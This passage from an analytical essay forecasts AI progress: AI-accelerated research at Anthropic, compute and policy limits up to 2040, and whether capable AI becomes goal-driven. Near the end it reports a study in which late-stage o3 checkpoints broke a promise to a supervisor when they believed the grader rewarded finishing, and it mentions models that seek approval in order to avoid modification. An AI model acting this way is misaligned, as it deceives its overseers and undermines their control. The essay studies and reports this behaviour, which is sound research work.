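### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". By Cotra's account, the company reaches this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

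Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version was less definite. Its central estimate was a factor of just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it found a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. It also agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

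At the start of November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this, but it means the statement is a forecast by a well-informed company rather than a second measurement of a doubling.

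### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and thought that other factors probably influenced the acceleration's start in late 2025. Lifland and colleagues reached their figure of 1.7 by attributing 80% of the extra pace to AI. Dividing the gain multiplicatively instead, as 1.9^0.8, gives 1.67, which is only slightly lower. The result depends much more on the overall pace and AI's share of the gain.

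| Overall pace | Speed-up from AI if its share is 80% | Speed-up from AI if its share is 44% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 1.9 |

The lower share follows from an argument by Tadepalli. A company whose researchers suddenly work faster has a strong reason to give them more computing power, because otherwise their ideas have to wait to be tested. If labour and computing power for experiments grew by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of the gain under Greenblatt's formula. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%. Tadepalli likewise puts AI's share below half.

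*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. This doesn't refute Tadepalli's argument, which is about the chips used to run experiments. But he infers the growth in those chips from what Anthropic had reason to do, which is weaker evidence than a measurement.

AI would still be the reason Anthropic bought the extra chips, so in one sense they would count as part of AI's contribution too. The distinction matters for forecasts because the speed of a loop that needs new chips is limited by how fast factories can supply them, while a loop that needs only better software could run on the chips a company already has.

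### Why 1.7 times faster progress needs much faster staff

A company's staff could become 1.7 times as productive without progress speeding up nearly as much, because progress also depends on training models with more computing power and running experiments to test ideas.

Suppose that software and training compute each accounted for half of past progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve 2.4 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast, since the average of 2.4 and 1 is 1.7. If labour and experiments matter equally to software, its pace rises with the square root of labour, so staff would have to do about 5.8 (2.4²) times as much work. If staff were only 1.7 times as productive, software would improve 1.3 times as fast and overall progress would be 1.15 times as fast.

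Using similar reasoning, Cotra finds that doubling the pace of overall progress would at first require labour to speed up four to nine times. The required speedup then rises because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, and she suggests it may be about tenfold by now. She compares a tenfold speedup to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, since large teams don't get proportionally more done per hour.

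In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt gives a lower estimate, that making labour four times as fast would make progress 1.75 times as fast. He thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had sped up labour this much and put the true figure at about 1.55 times. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected overall progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

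Anthropic's staff informally put their speed-up at about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's estimate. The match is weak support because such self-reports have a poor record. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier survey of the company's staff provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR's previous research had also shown that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers took about 20% longer with AI.

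Code output can be measured without relying on people's opinions. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, doesn't conclude that research output also rose eightfold, but researchers' output more than doubled in every model he tried. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If AI needs twice as many lines for the same job, the eightfold rise in code represents only a fourfold rise in coding work done.

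### Choosing better experiments

Researchers can also get more out of the same chips by choosing better experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this skill separately from coding. They wrote eight open-ended problems in AI research, on topics such as selecting training data and modelling human preferences, and recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each expert or AI model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and ran the code for all of them. Each attempt could use one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours.

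Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model with the best expert attempt on each problem. If the expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a result that a model reached in 20, the model scored 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. It refused to attempt one problem, but leaving that problem out for everyone barely changed its score. The leading models' scores had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

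The quality of the models' final results doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. Both trends are possible because progress on a problem tends to slow once the easy gains are gone. A model with a score of 2.3 matches the expert's final result after about 17 hours, but may improve on it only slightly in the remaining 23. The efficiency trend is good news for a company that repeats familiar kinds of research, but the slower trend may be the better guide if the company needs results that nobody has reached before.

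If a score of 2.3 carried over to a whole company, the company would get as much from its experiments as if it had 2.3 times the computing power. By Greenblatt's formula, that would make software progress about 1.5 times as fast (2.3^0.45). But every problem in the test had quick, clear feedback, and the models didn't have to decide which problems were worth solving.

Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into the AI Futures Model. This raised the model's estimate of the chance that better taste alone would sustain an explosion from 51% to 88%, and moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the substitution naive because it assumes that the three-month doubling continues and applies to research at leading companies. A trend in the opposite direction, or one based on final results, would not justify the same change in the forecasts.

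### Running out of experiments

Automated researchers would still need to test their ideas. Under Greenblatt's formula, extra labour always helps, and a thousand times as much labour on the same chips speeds up software progress about 45-fold. Stricter models cap progress however much labour is added, because some knowledge comes only from experiments.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that METR's findings rule out the lowest ceilings some economists have proposed on how much extra labour can speed up progress, since it has already roughly doubled the pace. The findings don't rule out a somewhat higher ceiling, which Davidson always found more plausible. His argument is weaker if Tadepalli is right, because a company that added chips along with labour hasn't tested what happens when chips are scarce.

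Some improvements may also work only in larger training runs, so a company with a fixed stock of chips might never discover them. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which counts against this worry, but Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis.

Davidson divides the feedback loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. METR's report greatly raised his estimate of the first link, because a modest improvement in models had produced a large increase in labour. It changed his view of the second only slightly. On the third, if AI didn't cause the recent speed-up, then progress must have been easier to make than expected, which would also strengthen the feedback loop.

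He therefore came to think it much more likely that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more likely that an intelligence explosion would follow. Even if AI did all of a company's research, each improvement could still take longer than the last.

### Naam's case for a weak loop

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, expects AI to progress extremely fast compared with nearly any other technology, but doesn't expect runaway acceleration. He estimates that the loop of AI improving AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He thinks keeping up the present pace already takes exponentially more resources, so companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

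Naam's claim is about the ratio of a to b. Researchers can estimate this ratio from past research, because when effort grows steadily, software eventually grows at a/b times the rate of effort. If a company's research effort doubled every year and its software doubled every two years, a/b would be 0.5. But effort is hard to measure, since nobody knows how many human researchers a thousand AI agents are worth. This is one reason estimates differ so much. The AI Futures Model gives a 51% chance of a self-sustaining loop even when only taste improves. Naam's figure, read as a/b, is only 0.1 to 0.2, and the loop needs a ratio of at least 1 to sustain itself.

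AI still speeds up software progress when the feedback ratio a/b is below 1. If AI multiplies the work of a steadily growing staff and stock of chips, software progress eventually settles at 1 / (1 − a/b) times its pace without AI.

| Strength of the loop (a/b) | Lasting pace of software progress |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.58 | 2.4 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | Keeps accelerating or has no steady limit |

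In the earlier example, software had to improve 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast. A lasting speed-up of that size needs a loop strength of only 0.58. If METR is right about the pace and about AI's share, the loop could be three to six times as strong as Naam estimates and still be too weak for an explosion.

The speed-up might also be temporary, because research effort jumps when AI first becomes useful, and progress could surge until the easiest new ideas are gone. Or the loop could be stronger than 1 and just beginning. A single year at twice the old pace is consistent with all of these possibilities.

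Naam wrote in September, five weeks before METR's report, that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. The report weakens that part of his argument but does not disprove his estimate. He acknowledged that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, that he could be next, and that better data is needed. Noah Smith, who published the essay in his newsletter, is agnostic about an explosion but expects the AI of 2040 to "look godlike" with or without one.

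### Patel on narrow progress

Patel's published replies to critics mostly concern whether better AI research would improve AI at other things. One reader who uses AI at work every day said it was far less capable than Patel's essay suggested. Patel agreed that models are still worse than people at almost everything. He said GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor.

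He replied that GPT-6 is nevertheless far better than GPT-3 at practically everything, and he expects the gains from automated research to be just as broad. Methods developed for one purpose also tend to work for others. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, and it proved good at predicting text and generating images. They refined reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems before applying them more widely.

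These are good reasons to expect advances in AI research to carry over to some of the other skills a goal engine needs. They don't counter Naam's argument, because a method can be useful in every field and still become harder to improve each year. Patel's point that researchers can measure their progress supports a high value of a but doesn't provide a value for b.

### What data from 2027 could settle

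Another year of benchmark scores may not be enough to tell the cases apart. In the accelerating case in the first table, the pace of software progress rises by about 35% in a year, and in the slowing case it falls by about 23%, so the first pace is then about 1.75 times the second. That gap is smaller than the one between the ends of METR's interval for AECI, which runs from 1.5 to 2.8, a ratio of almost 1.9. After two years the paces would differ by a factor of more than three, which would be much easier to detect. But the measurements could get worse in the meantime as models improve, since Kinniment and colleagues report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

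Figures on Anthropic's computing power for experiments would help more. If the company's pace kept rising while this computing power grew no faster than before, software improvements would be driving the acceleration. If the pace rose only when the company added chips, the supply of chips would limit the loop, as Tadepalli's argument suggests.

A company could also randomly assign research projects to teams using either its newest model or one from a year earlier, then compare the chip time and working days each team needed to reach the same result. This would apply TasteVal's method to real research and replace staff estimates with measurements. Some projects would have to be ones that can't be scored quickly, and the company would have to let outsiders check the results.

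If overall progress reached three or four times its old rate by the end of 2027, without faster growth in chips, Naam's estimate would be very hard to defend. A pace that stayed near twice the old rate would suggest a feedback loop that helps a lot but doesn't explode, and a return to the old rate would suggest that AI had mostly used up the easy ideas sooner. Even then, a goal engine could arrive before 2040 if companies kept adding researchers and chips.

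## Whether computing power, money and policy allow growth until 2040

AI companies can't keep adding chips at the recent rate until 2040, because they would run out of money and electricity first. If progress toward a goal engine comes from growth in computing power, the engine is most likely to arrive while that growth is fastest. A deliberate slowdown, a war or a financial crash could end the fast growth early.

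### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote the "biological anchors" report, one of the best-known AI forecasts based on computing power. She estimated how many calculations it would take to train transformative AI, and when somebody would be able and willing to pay for them.

Nobody knew the first number, so Cotra based several guesses on biology. The main ones started from the amount of computing a human brain does. Each assumed a different length of task for the AI to practise, from seconds to years, and longer tasks take more computing to practise. Another guess counted all the computing that animal brains have done during evolution. Epoch AI explains that Cotra took a weighted average and left a 10% chance that all the guesses were far too low. In Epoch AI's comparison of forecasts, her model gives transformative AI an 8% chance of arriving by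 2030 and a median arrival date of 2052.

Critics mocked the stranger anchors, but these hardly affected the result. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the highest and lowest cancel out, and the dates barely change if only the most plausible anchor remains. The growth rate matters much more. The model GPT-3 had taken about 10^23 calculations to train, and the gap between that and transformative AI was roughly twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. At steady growth, the time needed to close it is:

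years needed = log(gap) ÷ log(growth per year)

Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, which would close the gap in 22 years. It actually grew about 10.7-fold a year, which would close it in 12. (Her median was later than 2042 because the full model covers many possible gaps and lets growth in spending slow down.)

Cotra came close on spending and chip prices, and most of her error was in the rate of algorithmic progress. According to her main source, a paper on image recognition, researchers by 2019 could match a 2012 system with 44 times less computing, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra expected slower progress towards transformative AI and assumed about 1.3-fold. Epoch AI's later figure for leading models is 3.0-fold. Over ten years, algorithms become 14 times as efficient at 1.3-fold a year and 59,000 times as efficient at 3.0-fold. Cotra had warned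 that she had spent less time on her estimate of algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

When John Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's later version of the model, the result was 2030. This is a reason to be wary of precise-looking forecasts in general. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had complained that the 2020 model was overconfident because it used single values for uncertain growth rates. The 2020 model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

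### From 2050 to 2040, and then to the early 2030s

Cotra (2022), in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She had assumed that such AI would need to do nearly everything a remote worker can do, especially in science. Her most important reason for the change was that she now thought automating most AI research would be enough. If people needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI that made the work go ten times as fast would shorten the wait to one year.

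A lower bar also reduced Cotra's estimate of the cost of training. She had thought that AI would have to practise learning difficult new skills from scratch, with each attempt taking a long time. Automated AI researchers might manage without that ability and develop it later. She also found that she had underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computing a dollar bought in 2020. By her assumptions, the correction equalled about eight years of falling chip prices, but less than two years of total growth in effective compute.

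Cotra admitted that social pressure might have affected her forecasts. Most of her friends expected AI soon, and she constantly heard that her dates were too late but hardly ever that they were too early.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole method. In a written conversation with Ngo in late 2021, he argued that because people know how brains and computers use energy, they can see that the two amounts are "basically unanchored from each other". He thought anyone who knew how the first AGI would work would say the same about computation. He also expected researchers to find a new AI method long before the 2050s if the existing one was that slow.

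The objection is sound, because nothing about how engineers build AI implies that it needs as much computing as a brain. But it doesn't explain why Cotra's date was too late, since correcting the growth rates alone brings it forward to about 2030. No new method has replaced deep learning either. According to Astral Codex Ten, the anchors fit how far AI has come and how far it still seems to have to go. This is only an impression, since it can't be tested until AI has covered the remaining distance.

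Cotra now uses different milestones. In *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026), AI reaches "parity" in a field when removing the AI would slow the work more than removing all the people. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, her median forecasts are early 2030 for parity in AI research and mid-2032 for parity in AI production, which includes chip factories and power plants.

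Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that post in spring 2026, expected parity in AI research in early 2031. His median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI was mid-2034. Both forecasters therefore expected something close to a goal engine well before 2040, and they made these forecasts months before METR's November findings.

### What can grow until 2030 but not until 2040

Effective compute grew 10.7-fold per year from roughly 2020 to 2025. Computing power contributed a factor of about 3.6 and algorithms a factor of about 3.0. Computing power grew because companies spent more, got more computing per dollar and trained their models for longer.

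The table extends some illustrative growth rates. Spending starts from the $100 billion that customers paid for Nvidia's chips in 2024. Electricity use starts from a hypothetical training run in 2026 that draws one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

| Input | Yearly growth | In 2030 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI chips | 2-fold | $6.4 trillion | Exceeds today's world economy in 2034 |
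| Electricity for the largest training run | 2-fold | 16 gigawatts | Exceeds today's world electricity output in 2038 |
| Training data | 1.9-fold | 13 times as much as in 2026 | 7,800 times as much |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3-fold | 81 times as high as in 2026 | 4.8 million times as high |

Money is the firmest limit. In 2030, chips alone would cost about 6% of a $100 trillion world economy, which is conceivable if AI brings in enough revenue to pay for them. Four more annual doublings would raise that cost to nearly the entire $100 trillion. The economy could grow too, but it would have to double every year to keep up.

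Chip factories may become a limit sooner. AI companies can outbid makers of phones and laptops for existing capacity, but only until they have taken all of it. If AI used a tenth of the world's advanced chip output and doubled its share every year, it would use all of it in a little over three years. After that, AI's supply could grow only as fast as companies built new factories, which cost billions of dollars each. Greenblatt expects growth in computing power to start slowing within about three years, either for this reason or because investors hesitate to spend such large sums. He already saw signs of a memory chip shortage in early 2026.

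Companies also can't keep making training runs longer. Extending a run from three months to six doubles the computation, but a run of several years would finish with outdated chips and methods.

The row for data rests on a 2022 finding, known as Chinchilla, that the best use of extra computing is to increase a model's size and its training data by the same proportion. A hundred times as much computing therefore requires ten times as much data. A reader of Cotra's update estimated that her median model would need about seven times as much text as was publicly available in 2022. People will not write thousands of times as much text by 2040, so most of the data would have to come from machines or from AI practising tasks.

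So far this hasn't stopped progress. Todd lists four sources of improvement that have all kept working: training on text, training by trial and error, using more computing power while a model answers, and better software for agents. Only the first depends heavily on new text.

Algorithms have no comparable physical limit, although nobody knows how efficient they can get.

### If spending stops growing

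Six years of growth at 10.7-fold a year covers about half of the twelve orders of magnitude in Cotra's report. When AI would cover the other half depends on what keeps growing after 2026.

| What happens after 2026 | Yearly growth in effective compute | Gap closes in about |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power and algorithms keep their recent pace | 10.7-fold | 2032 |
| Spending stays level, chips get 1.3 times as cheap each year and algorithms keep their pace | 3.9-fold | 2036 |
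| Computing power stops growing and algorithms keep their pace | 3.0-fold | 2038 |
| Spending stays level, and chips and algorithms both improve 1.3-fold a year | 1.7-fold | 2051 |

The end of the spending boom would therefore not push the date past 2040 unless progress in algorithms slowed as well. It might slow, because researchers test new algorithms on the same chips that companies would no longer be buying in growing numbers. The 2040 date depends heavily on the number that Cotra got wrong in 2020, which is just as hard to predict now.

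The table assumes that Cotra's gap is about the right size. If the gap were three orders of magnitude wider, the recent pace would still close it by 2035, but level spending with fast progress in algorithms would take until about 2041.

### Fast years and slow years

A forecaster who doesn't trust any particular estimate of the gap can still use the growth rates. Suppose the effective compute a goal engine needs is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next ten orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, it covers about one order of magnitude in the first year, so the chance of reaching the required amount that year is about 10%. If it only doubled each year, it would cover 0.3 of an order of magnitude, and the chance would be 3%.

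To get from yearly chances to a total, multiply together the chances that the engine doesn't arrive in each year, and subtract the result from 1. With a 10% chance each year from 2027 to 2030 and 3% each year from 2031 to 2039, the total is:

1 − 0.90^4 × 0.97^9 ≈ 50%

If the engine has a 10% chance of arriving in each of 13 years, given that it hasn't arrived earlier, its chance of arriving within those 13 years is 1 − 0.90^13, or about 75%.

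| Case | Yearly chance, 2027–2030 | Yearly chance, 2031–2039 | Total before 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth slows after 2030 | 10% | 3% | 50% |
| Growth never slows | 10% | 10% | 75% |
| Growth slows after 2028 | 10% for two years, then 3% | 3% | 42% |
| Cheaper hardware makes up for part of the slowdown | 10% | 6% | 62% |
| Automated research speeds up progress from 2028 | 10%, then 20% from 2028 | 3% | 65% |

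In the first case, two-thirds of the total probability falls in the first four years. If 2030 ended without a goal engine, the chance of one before 2040 would drop to 24%. So someone can think a goal engine quite likely by 2030 and still give only even odds of one by 2040.

The drop to 3% is debatable. If the computing needed is equally likely to fall in any of ten orders of magnitude, the first case gives 68% rather than 50%, because each amount that proves too small makes the remaining ones more likely. A constant 3% suits someone who would see four years of failure as a sign that more computing isn't enough.

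Cotra's 2022 forecast had a similar shape, but the fast years came later. She gave transformative AI a 35% chance by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Those figures imply a chance of about 6% a year in the late 2030s and about 2% a year in the 2040s, if it hasn't already arrived. One reader thought this fall was too steep, because nobody can know exactly when growth will level off. The same objection applies to a sharp break in 2030.

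Automated research could add to already fast growth before 2030, or it could keep algorithms improving afterwards, when companies can no longer multiply their staff and chips. If the later improvement raised the annual chance after 2030 from 3% to 8%, and the annual chance in the early years stayed at 10%, the total chance would be 69%.

Robots that build power stations and chip factories would also ease the physical limits, but forecasters disagree widely about when that could happen. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra says that AI able to sustain itself without people is more likely than not within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. He concludes from his reporting on self-driving cars and delivery robots that work in the physical world always takes longer than people expect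 and needs a lot of capital. If Lee is right, human labour will still limit how fast data centres are built in 2040.

### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

Many published forecasts don't account for a deliberate slowdown in AI development. Lifland and colleagues left it out of their November 2026 forecast, though in the same post they called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If governments took that advice, the forecast would no longer apply. Greenblatt says his dates account for ordinary regulation but mostly ignore aggressive government action, which he says may be a mistake. Cotra's 2020 report didn't try to model outside events that might halt AI research.

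Leaving policy out of a model of technology is reasonable, but the resulting date is not an overall prediction. A commenter on Cotra's 2022 update pointed out that if regulation delayed AI by 20 years, all such forecasts would have left out one of the biggest influences on the date.

The commenter thought governments could slow AI if they wanted to. Chip factories are expensive and few, so a government can find and control them. Governments already restrict nuclear power and human cloning, and in 2020 they ordered much of the world's population to stay home. Another reader replied that people tend to dismiss each advance in AI once it has happened, so they may not demand action until it is too late. Governments also want powerful AI for themselves. The reply is stronger if a goal engine arrives quickly, because there would be little time to pass laws. In the slower cases, where AI visibly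 replaces workers for ten years before a goal engine exists, voters would have time to react.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a slowdown is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. Its scenario, Plan A, is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 by agreeing to a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions. They spend the extra decade making AI safe and spreading its power more widely, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026).

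Even so, AI would transform the economy in the meantime, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. Such an economy would probably have a world-class goal engine years before 2040, unless the agreement allowed only limited services that leave the planning to people. So the engine could arrive before Shapira's date even if Plan A delayed superintelligence for ten years.

Semafor reports criticism from accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible and reject the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. Kokotajlo answered that he isn't against growth, but that people have to avoid the risks to enjoy it.

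Other critics accept the danger but question the politics. A consultant to the AI Futures Project argued that the plan focuses too much on rivalry between the United States and China and too little on politics within each country. American politicians of both parties fear that opponents will use AI against them, and Chinese leaders care greatly about stability. Each government might therefore slow AI for its own reasons, even without trusting the other. The consultant also advised that the scenario give no dates after the agreement, because the pace would then depend on research results and votes that nobody can foresee.

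That advice is right for forecasting. The plan's 2040 date reflects how long a delay its authors chose to recommend, so it isn't independent evidence for forecasts that name the same year. The two governments have not signed such a deal.

The length and type of a slowdown matter more than whether one happens. In the case where the chance of a goal engine is 10% a year for four years and 3% a year afterwards, a pause in all progress from 2028 through 2032 would lower the chance of one before 2040 only from 50% to 42%, if progress then resumed where it had left off. The pause would delay the fast years, but only five slow years would move past the deadline. The drop would be smaller still if chip factories kept working during the pause, because companies would restart with more computing power.

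A lasting agreement would do far more. If it held the chance to 1% a year from 2028 onwards, the total chance would be 20%. Dismantling the chip factories could have a similar effect, because companies would need years to rebuild them after the agreement ended.

### War and financial crashes

A war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, is the most obvious shock that could unintentionally slow AI. Sarma and colleagues use a Taiwan crisis as an example of an event that governments should plan for even if they think it is unlikely.

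Such a war would stop new chips from arriving, but existing ones would keep running. If computing power stayed level for three years instead of growing 3.6-fold a year, companies would end up with about a 47th of what they would otherwise have had. At its earlier growth rate of 10.7-fold a year, effective compute grows 47-fold in about 1.6 years. So a three-year interruption would delay AI by less than two years, provided that algorithms kept improving and the chip supply then grew as fast as before. The delay would be much longer if the war destroyed the factories or data centres, or if governments took the remaining chips for other uses.

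A financial crash would affect AI progress by reducing spending. AI companies depend on investors who expect profits years from now, and those investors could lose confidence even while the technology improved. After the internet bubble burst in 2000, the Nasdaq share index lost more than three-quarters of its value and didn't regain its peak until 2015, but internet use grew every year. A similar crash in AI would leave many cheap chips behind. It would also make a second boom harder to finance, which matters because the fast growth can't last long anyway.

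A crash that delayed everything by two years would lower the 50% estimate to 47%. A crash that permanently ended the fast growth after 2028 would lower it to 42%, as would a five-year pause.

Forecasters can weight these cases by probability. Someone who gives a 70% chance of no major interruption, 20% of a five-year pause and 10% of a lasting agreement should put the chance of a goal engine before 2040 at about 45%, instead of 50%. Policy matters more to people who expect AI early. If they put the chance of a goal engine at 95%, 90% and 30% in those three cases, their overall estimate would be about 88%, and the lasting agreement would account for more than half of the remaining doubt.

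## Whether more capable AI becomes an optimiser of consequences

Most published forecasts give a date for AI that can do certain tasks. They apply to a goal engine only if AI with those abilities will also pursue whatever goal people set it. The usual argument that it will has three premises: hard tasks require a system to choose actions by their results, training strengthens whatever gets results, and one general method of getting results works better than many specialised ones.

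### Tasks that people can describe only by their results

*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* (2024), a report by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from the work people most want AI to do, such as curing cancer. A cook can make a cake by following exact instructions, but nobody has instructions for curing cancer. People can only describe the result they want, with the cancer cells gone and the patient otherwise unharmed. The work also takes years, demands many different skills and runs into unforeseen obstacles, so a system can't do it with memorised responses. It has to recognise which options lead to the result, including options that nobody has tried.

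The report calls such a system approximately consequentialist. Its success depends on its actions only through the state of the world they bring about:

P(success | final state, actions) = P(success | final state)

If a system's goal is to cure a patient, doctors can judge whether it succeeded by checking whether the patient is cured, without knowing which experiments it ran. Whether it kept a rule such as "never lie" depends on its actions along the way. A system can have both a goal and a rule, for example by looking for a cure without lying to anyone.

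This argument is good for a system that does the whole job alone, but much weaker for AI that works in a team. If people set the direction and hand over one well-described task at a time, they are the ones who choose actions by their results, and the AI can be indispensable without making such choices. Narayanan expects most offices to work this way.

### Imitation as another route to ability

Byrnes, who expects a new kind of AI to replace language models, reaches a similar conclusion in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). An AI that founds companies and runs them for years can't be acting at random, and Byrnes argues that only two explanations for its success work in practice. One is consequentialism, in which the system searches for actions that lead to some outcome, as a cook does when putting on oven mitts before lifting a hot pot. The other is imitation, in which the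 system predicts what a skilled person would do next and does that.

He thinks language models owe almost all their ability to imitation, which makes them the obvious objection to the premise. They have reached expert level at many tasks without, in his view, choosing much by results. He answers that imitation can't take AI far beyond what people have already done. Either a different kind of AI will go further, or someone will change language models so that they can, and he expects both routes to depend on consequentialism.

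Byrnes imagines a thousand people who each spend a month learning category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, and keep a diary as they learn. A model trained on the diaries would learn category theory and the usual beginners' mistakes. He doubts that it would learn how to make sense of an unfamiliar subject.

One commenter objected that people are consequentialists themselves, so a good enough imitation of people would include their pursuit of goals. This objection seriously weakens the argument as a guide to Shapira's date. Byrnes is explaining how AI could go far beyond all human knowledge, but a world-class goal engine only has to match the best people. If imitation can reproduce a first-rate founder, it can produce a goal engine without consequentialist training. Byrnes would have to reply, as he did in his interview with Shapira, that models imitate what people do over minutes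 or hours much better than what they do over weeks and months. METR's tests have since reached tasks of a working week, though only in software.

### Training that strengthens whatever works

Models are also no longer trained only by imitation. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Byrnes says that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 learned this way to notice when they were on the wrong track and to try one strategy after another, habits that help with almost any goal.

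Byrnes still sees this as a little consequentialism on top of imitation, because he thinks trial and error adds so little information. Commenters replied that companies are devoting a growing share of training to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can also add more than Byrnes allows. After an unusually long run of it, one small model succeeded every time at some tasks it had previously failed no matter how many attempts it made.

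A model that scores well may be pursuing either the purpose of the task or the score itself. Its behaviour looks the same in both cases as long as the grader, the automatic process that scores the model's work, rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a way to tell the two apart.

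The researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other these preferences were reversed. They planted these beliefs through training because a model might disbelieve a statement in its instructions or recognise it as a test. Both copies then faced a coding task that made them choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and finishing the job. The models came from an early and a late point in one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training.

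| Stage of the run | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Coding style showed a similar trend. Averaged over 14 evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers, for example on whether to use single or double quotation marks. Their choices between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with published weights, shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and a version trained to cheat on tests shifted by an average of 86 points.

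These models were choosing by results, since the late version did opposite things depending on what it believed would earn a reward. The result also matters for Israetel's argument that a superintelligence would notice a reversed goal. He told Shapira that an adult who felt a sudden urge to hurt a child would ask what was wrong with them. Shapira answered that a serial killer could ask the same question and approve of the urge. The experiment supports Shapira's view. Some of the late model's reasoning acknowledged the conflict with what its developers wanted, but it still followed the grader. A change of belief was enough to redirect it, and there was no sign that its deeper understanding hindered this. But o3 is far from the superintelligence Israetel had in mind, and he could fairly say that a wiser system would behave differently.

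Seeking a grader's approval is much narrower than pursuing goals in general. The models had two options and could expect to be graded at the end of the task, whereas a founder may wait years for customers to judge the work. Højmark and colleagues point out that without a grader there is no approval to seek, so a model that had learned only to seek approval would have no goal during the long, unsupervised work a goal engine has to do.

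They also describe a model that seeks approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later. That model would already be pursuing a long-term goal. Their method can't distinguish it from a model that seeks approval for its own sake, because both do what the grader rewards while the grader is present.

### General methods and special ones

Shapira compares AI with computer chips to support the premise that one general method will win. General-purpose processors replaced specialised circuits in devices from arcade games to toothbrushes, and he expects AI to converge in the same way on systems that accept any goal.

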